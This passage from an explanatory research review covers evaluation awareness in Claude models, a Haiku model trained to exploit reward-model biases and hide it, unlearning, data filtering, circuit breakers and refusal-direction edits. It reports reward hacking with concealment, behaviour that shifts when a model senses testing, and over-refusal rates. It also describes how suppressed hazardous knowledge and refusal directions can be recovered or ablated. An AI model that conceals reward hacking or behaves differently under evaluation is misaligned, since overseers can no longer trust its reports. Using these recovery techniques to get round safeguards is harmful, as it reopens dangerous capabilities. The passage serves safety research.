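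The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any token showed awareness of being tested. More than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

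They then steered Opus with the difference in activations between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched prompt. Steering towards awareness raised measured awareness on all six evaluations in the main experiment, and steering away from it lowered measured awareness. This held even on knowledge tests where the model never wrote about being tested.

The steering result is not fully independent of the measurement, because the researchers steered the model at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. A description of the activation might therefore mention testing less often only because they had subtracted a vector for testing from it. Their third experiment avoids this problem because it changed only the prompts. They rewrote eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the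 differences were within the noise. Together with the low rates on real coding work, this suggests that the method measures something about the model's own state. But the scale is arbitrary, so a reading of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model suspects a test a fifth of the time.

The autoencoder can also help to tell a disposition from a portrayal. The researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in the model that scored its answers, such as a bias towards recipes with chocolate. During training, it had also learned to hide this. When an AI auditor asked it for recipes and applied the autoencoder to its replies, the descriptions sometimes identified the chocolate as an attempt to exploit a known bias. Nobody had asked the model to play a sycophant, so this is evidence of a disposition. The result depends on the layer, because an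 autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the motive that connected them. The autoencoder had also started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn partly on what that model had learned about the biases.

### Character training that stays narrow

Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on bad advice about cars affected answers about almost everything.

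One possible reason is that training generalises broadly when it can select a character the model already learned in pre-training. Web text contains many villains and helpful consultants, which would explain why 120 good examples were enough to restore the assistant character. When a developer wants a particular response to an unusual dilemma, little existing text may describe a character who would respond that way, so the model may have to learn it case by case. This is speculative, and it doesn't explain every failure, since honesty is a familiar trait.

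By itself, Lindsey's remark is evidence of weak generalisation rather than retention. The old behaviour is evidently still in the model, but a behaviour counts as retained only if it has stopped appearing by default. Suppose training stops a model from flattering people about their essays, but the model still flatters them about their business plans. Training never suppressed the flattery about business plans, so there is no hidden behaviour to bring back.

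Whether training removed the model's flattery about essays or only suppressed it depends on how the model produces flattery. If the same mechanism produces flattery in both cases, it must still be in the network, and training can only have stopped it from acting on essays. If each case has its own mechanism, training may have removed one and left the other. The broad effects of persona vectors make a shared mechanism plausible, but the vectors mostly come from models instructed to portray a trait.

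A better test would build the vector from conversations about business plans in which the model flatters people without being told to. The researcher would then add the vector, at a strength within the natural range, while the model discusses essays, and trace which connections carry the effect. If the flattery returned through the same connections that produce it for business plans, that would be good evidence of retention.

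## What happens when training aims to erase a behaviour or to anchor a safeguard

Developers don't design ordinary safety training to remove a model's ability to answer harmful requests. That may be why models retain harmful behaviour, rather than a general inability of networks to lose what they have learned. If so, developers should be able to remove a behaviour by training specifically for that, and to train a safeguard that steering can't easily switch off.

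### Unlearning and how to test it

Unlearning methods fine-tune a trained model on two sets of text. One contains what the developer wants removed, such as documents about hacking, and the other contains ordinary text that the model should handle as before. Some methods make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Others, such as representation misdirection for unlearning, disrupt the model's activations on that text so that later layers can't use them.

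Developers usually use an exam to check whether training has erased a model's knowledge. One common exam, WMDP, consists of four-way multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone cause harm, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25 per cent. A model that still has the knowledge but can't retrieve it would get the same score. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten specific facts until researchers changed the questions and chose their prompts strategically. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports a maximum recovery rate of 84.3 per cent of tests.

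Other tests involve looking inside the model or retraining it. If a probe can pick out the right answers from the model's activations on questions the probe hasn't seen before, the activations contain those answers. But a failed probe doesn't prove that the answers are gone.

Relearning speed is another clue, since someone who once spoke French picks it up again faster than a beginner. Suppose an unlearned model needs $n_u$ training steps to regain its old score, and a matched model that never had the knowledge needs $n_0$. The unlearned model can then skip a share

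$$1 - \frac{n_u}{n_0}$$

of the learning. With 300 steps against 10,000, that is 97 per cent. The hard part is getting hold of the matched model, because almost every large model has read almost everything.

Retraining a model on some of the facts it has unlearned, then testing it on the rest, can show whether unlearning erased them. Suppose a model has unlearned the phone numbers of 100 people. Retraining it on 80 of the numbers can't teach it the other 20, because phone numbers don't follow from one another. If the model then gives the other 20 correctly, they were still stored in the network after unlearning. Deeb and Roger ran a test of this kind in 2024. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning.

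Studies of the mechanism also suggest that unlearning can hide knowledge without erasing it. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) swapped activations and restored weights in unlearned models, and concluded that unlearning had changed how they retrieve knowledge without erasing it. Unlearning had also affected unrelated knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that directional ablation recovered much of what representation misdirection (RMU) had suppressed. *Erase or Hide* (2025) calls neurons that hide knowledge instead of erasing it "spurious unlearning neurons", and proposes a training method to suppress them.

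### What unlearning does to the neurons

In their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after unlearning, using publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cybersecurity. The figures here come from 凤凰网. The study used 23 models and 1,987 exam questions. Some of the models scored close to 25 per cent when they had to choose a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

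Training hid the knowledge in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger, and reading it scrambled the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam had this effect. In other models, including those trained simply to make the text less probable, the answer formed in the earlier layers and disappeared near the output. Neurons that were already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with one method.

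Both mechanisms are easy to describe as a control on top of existing knowledge, and undoing them brought back suppressed answers, as one would expect. In several of the models, which have about 460,000 neurons each, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. For two of the unlearning methods, removing one direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations raised the share of questions with the correct answer in first place from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

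The second experiment is stronger evidence of retention, because restoring neurons might put back some of the missing facts, while ablation can't. It also shows that the count of 14 may be too low. If the percentages refer to the same questions, models that started at 32 to 47 per cent were not among the 14, even though they had kept much of the knowledge.

The companion study by Shone and Dunlap suggests why training meant to erase facts hides them instead. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model get the fact wrong. Those neurons also affect other answers. One of them pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a question about a password-cracking program and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Blocking thousands of facts at a single point is a much smaller change than erasing them one by one without damaging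 the harmless facts next to them, so gradient descent will probably find the block first.

When researchers remove the neurons a model uses to recall a fact, the model still produces an answer. After they intervened on the neurons used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model output the name of Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A fluent wrong answer may therefore be a better sign than gibberish that the fact was removed.

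Fine-tuning in general seems to reuse what a model learned in pre-training. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuned models produced their new behaviours with neurons whose functions dated from pre-training. To test how useful this finding is, they had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 models with hidden behaviours, three times each. The auditor identified the behaviour in 40 per cent of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, 61 per cent when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75 per cent when it also had readings of the neurons. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the readings would have added little if fine-tuning had given the neurons new functions.

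### Models that never had the knowledge

The alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without certain kinds of biology. They tested the models on harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

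The filter worked in two stages. The researchers first used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The researchers then used a small classifier to select which of the rest to discard. The filtering accounted for less than 1 per cent of the computing used in training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

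The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but poorly on the filtered subject. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

This comparison is the best evidence so far on unlearning, because the filtered models are close to the matched models that a relearning test needs. They had the same architecture as the models with added safeguards and most of the same data, but they resisted retraining for more than ten times as long. By the measure above, a model with an added safeguard can skip roughly nine tenths or more of the learning that a filtered model needs, because it had retained most of what it seemed to lack.

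So a network's lack of a piece of knowledge can last, but current methods can't reliably remove knowledge once the network has used it for hundreds of billions of tokens.

In the neuron study, some of the correct answers that came first in the 14 unlearned models could have been good guesses. Multiple-choice questions can often be answered without knowing the subject, for instance when the right answer is the longest, and O'Brien and colleagues had to build versions of their exam that reduce such shortcuts. Testing a filtered model that had never read about cybersecurity would show how many correct answers to expect from guessing.

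Filtering has limits, though. The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. And 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion on which the models were trained, so the result shows that teaching them the missing information takes a lot of text, not that it can't be done. The models were also small and had no training as assistants. A more capable model might work out missing facts from related ones, which *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should control capabilities separately from alignment, lists as an open problem.

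Filtering training data also suits facts better than dispositions. A developer can leave out papers on virology, but a model learns to portray malice from novels, history and news, so a filter for malice would have to remove much of literature.

Finer filters may remove less of the useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens where earlier filters removed whole documents, and reports that this works at scale, even with imperfect labels, and doesn't harm alignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another option, in which developers train the model to store dangerous knowledge in one subset of the weights, which they can then delete.

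### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Work on the opposite problem, making a safeguard hard to disable, grew quickly in 2024 with two methods that act on the model's activations during training.

Circuit breaking, by Zou and colleagues, trains a model to keep its activations on harmless text unchanged and to make its activations on harmful text perpendicular to what they were. For example, training might move a harmful passage's activation from (3, 4) to (4, −3), which has a dot product of zero with the original. Later layers then lose whatever information they used to get from the old direction. A network can disrupt its processing of harmful text only if it still distinguishes that text from harmless text, so circuit breaking builds, by design, something like the mechanism that Shone and Dunlap found in unlearned models.

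Latent adversarial training turns steering into a training exercise. At each step, an adversary searches for a small push $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model behaves well in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(\theta,\, h(x)+\delta\big)\Big].$$

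Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model behaves and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the push.

Neither method has proved durable against someone who can retrain the model. Earlier benchmarks found circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant of the methods they compared, and O'Brien and colleagues used it, with and without latent adversarial training, as the baseline for their filtered models, which beat it by a wide margin. Adding latent adversarial training made little difference overall, although it helped against some prompt-based attacks. But circuit breaking, unlike filtering, made it harder for a model to use harmful information supplied in its prompt.

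### Building the push into the weights

A more direct approach takes the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues showed how to ablate and strengthens it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call this rank-one safety injection. They computed a direction $r$ by difference in means from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then edited every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

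$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\,\bar w^\top,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. The push along $r$ is $\alpha\,(\bar w\cdot x)$, or $\alpha$ times the average of the numbers in the ordinary output $Wx$. If $Wx$ is (4, −1, 3), the push is $2\alpha$ towards refusal. If it is (1, −4, 0), the push is $\alpha$ in the other direction. Nothing in the formula favours positive averages, so only testing can show whether the edit makes a model refuse more.

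In all nine chat models they tried, it did. Here are four of them, with the figures before and after the edit:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Adversarial prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
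| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |

General knowledge barely changed. False refusals increased most in the smallest models. The true increase is probably larger than measured, because the harmless requests were everyday instructions rather than questions that merely sound dangerous.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four "uncensored" models that others had fine-tuned to ignore safety. These models refused so rarely that comparing harmful with harmless requests gave a poor direction, and editing with it made three of the four refuse less often. The researchers got a better direction by adding an instruction to refuse while they recorded the activations. Models edited with this direction refused 22 to 36 percentage points more of the harmful requests, even without the instruction.

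The paper takes this as a sign that uncensored models keep a latent safety direction. That is plausible for the fourth model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, because its refusals rose from 66 to 89 per cent even when the direction was found without the instruction. For the other models, the direction may have come from the instruction, and Wang and colleagues found that refusing because of an instruction can work differently from refusing for safety.

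The edit made the Llama-based model refuse every plain harmful request, but 82 per cent of prompts that gave it a rule-breaking persona still worked, down from 90. Nor does the edit protect against ablation. Since $r$ has length one,

$$(I - r r^\top)\,W' = (I - r r^\top)\,W,$$

so ablating $r$ leaves exactly the matrix that it would have left without the edit. The safeguard is stronger, but it is in the same place.

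### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

Because harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, an attack can succeed by suppressing either one. *HARC* found that giving Llama 3.1 8B a persona suppressed refusal but left the recognition of harm intact. Rewording the request did the reverse, and disguising it as a programming task suppressed both. The harmfulness signal usually came back once the model had started on a harmful answer, but by then it was too late to change the reply.

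The method therefore trains a model to have both signals together, at the end of the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is a target. With $m = 0.5$, a model that recognises harm (0.6) but hardly moves towards refusal (0.1) has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. For harmless prompts the loss penalises both signals. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original's.

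The formula specifies each signal separately, and nothing in it makes one cause the other. The evidence that they become linked is that the two directions move closer together in the trained layers and stay closer in later layers.

These are the average success rates of four kinds of attack, along with the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that each model wrongly refused:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks that worked | Llama 3.1 8B: false refusals | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks that worked | Qwen2.5 7B: false refusals |
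|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43% | 11% | 63% | 9% |
| Example refusals | 16% | 24% | 26% | 34% |
| Preferences between answers | 7% | 49% | 32% | 17% |
| Circuit breakers | 12% | 11% | 51% | 6% |
| Representation bending | 8% | 88% | 2% | 100% |
| Coupling both directions | 9% | 4% | 13% | 3% |

Representation bending, a relative of circuit breaking, shows that a low attack success rate means little on its own, because a model that refuses everything would have a rate of zero. Circuit breakers worked well on Llama but had little effect on Qwen. Coupling made attacks succeed less often on both models and made false refusals rarer than in the original models, though on a second test Llama's false refusal rate rose slightly, from 7.4 to 8.1 per cent.

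It is less clear that the coupling alone explains the results. The model trained on example refusals used the same data but not the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original model's, and that term may account for much of the difference in false refusals. The coupling does seem to help, since false refusals were more common when the researchers applied it at only one of the two positions.

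Requests disguised as programming tasks remained the hardest to stop. Their success rate fell only from 35 to 29 per cent on Llama. On a 70-billion-parameter version it fell from 69 to 24 per cent, while the other attacks almost never worked. *HARC* explains this weakness by arguing that such requests produce activations almost perpendicular to both directions, which leaves the loss no signal to amplify. But the gradient of a cosine similarity $p$ with respect to the activation $h$ has length $\sqrt{1-p^2}/\lVert h\rVert$, which is greatest when the activation is perpendicular to the direction, for a given $\lVert h\rVert$. A simpler explanation is that the model was trained on plain harmful requests and never learned to recognise disguised ones.

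### A deeper safeguard or a switch that is harder to find

Anyone who knows how researchers look for a refusal direction can train a model to defeat the search. Muhamed, Diab and Smith at Carnegie Mellon University published such a defence, decoy direction optimisation, in September 2026. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, reports that it cut the success rate of ablating refusal in Llama 3 from 85 to 1.8 per cent, and kept it below 10 per cent in six model families. If the method does what its name suggests, the usual procedure finds a decoy, and whatever actually controls refusal is somewhere else. The defence is useful, but it doesn't mean the model holds refusal more deeply than before. An automated attack on the weights still worked 18 per cent of the time, down from 89.

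Latent adversarial training raises a similar problem, because a model trained against thousands of perturbations to its activations should resist the next one. Its resistance shows that the training worked, but is little evidence that the harmful behaviour is gone. A control that depends on a trigger can also survive steering, as planted backdoors mostly did unless researchers built the steering direction from the trigger itself.

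Resistance is better evidence when it holds up against a method the developer didn't train for. The filtered models weren't trained to resist fine-tuning, but they did resist it, because there was little in them to bring back. Coupling the two directions protected models from most hostile prompts, but about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo it.

A safeguard can't be robust in the way filtering is, because filtering relies on the model lacking something, while refusing is something the model does. As long as the model is able to answer, some change to its weights will make it answer. A refusal would be more deeply held if that change had serious drawbacks, for example if it also damaged the abilities that make the answer useful. Current methods aim for the reverse, because developers want a safeguard that leaves everything else in the model alone. *HARC* attributes its own fragility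 to this aim, since a change confined to two directions does little harm to other abilities but is easier to undo than a broad one.
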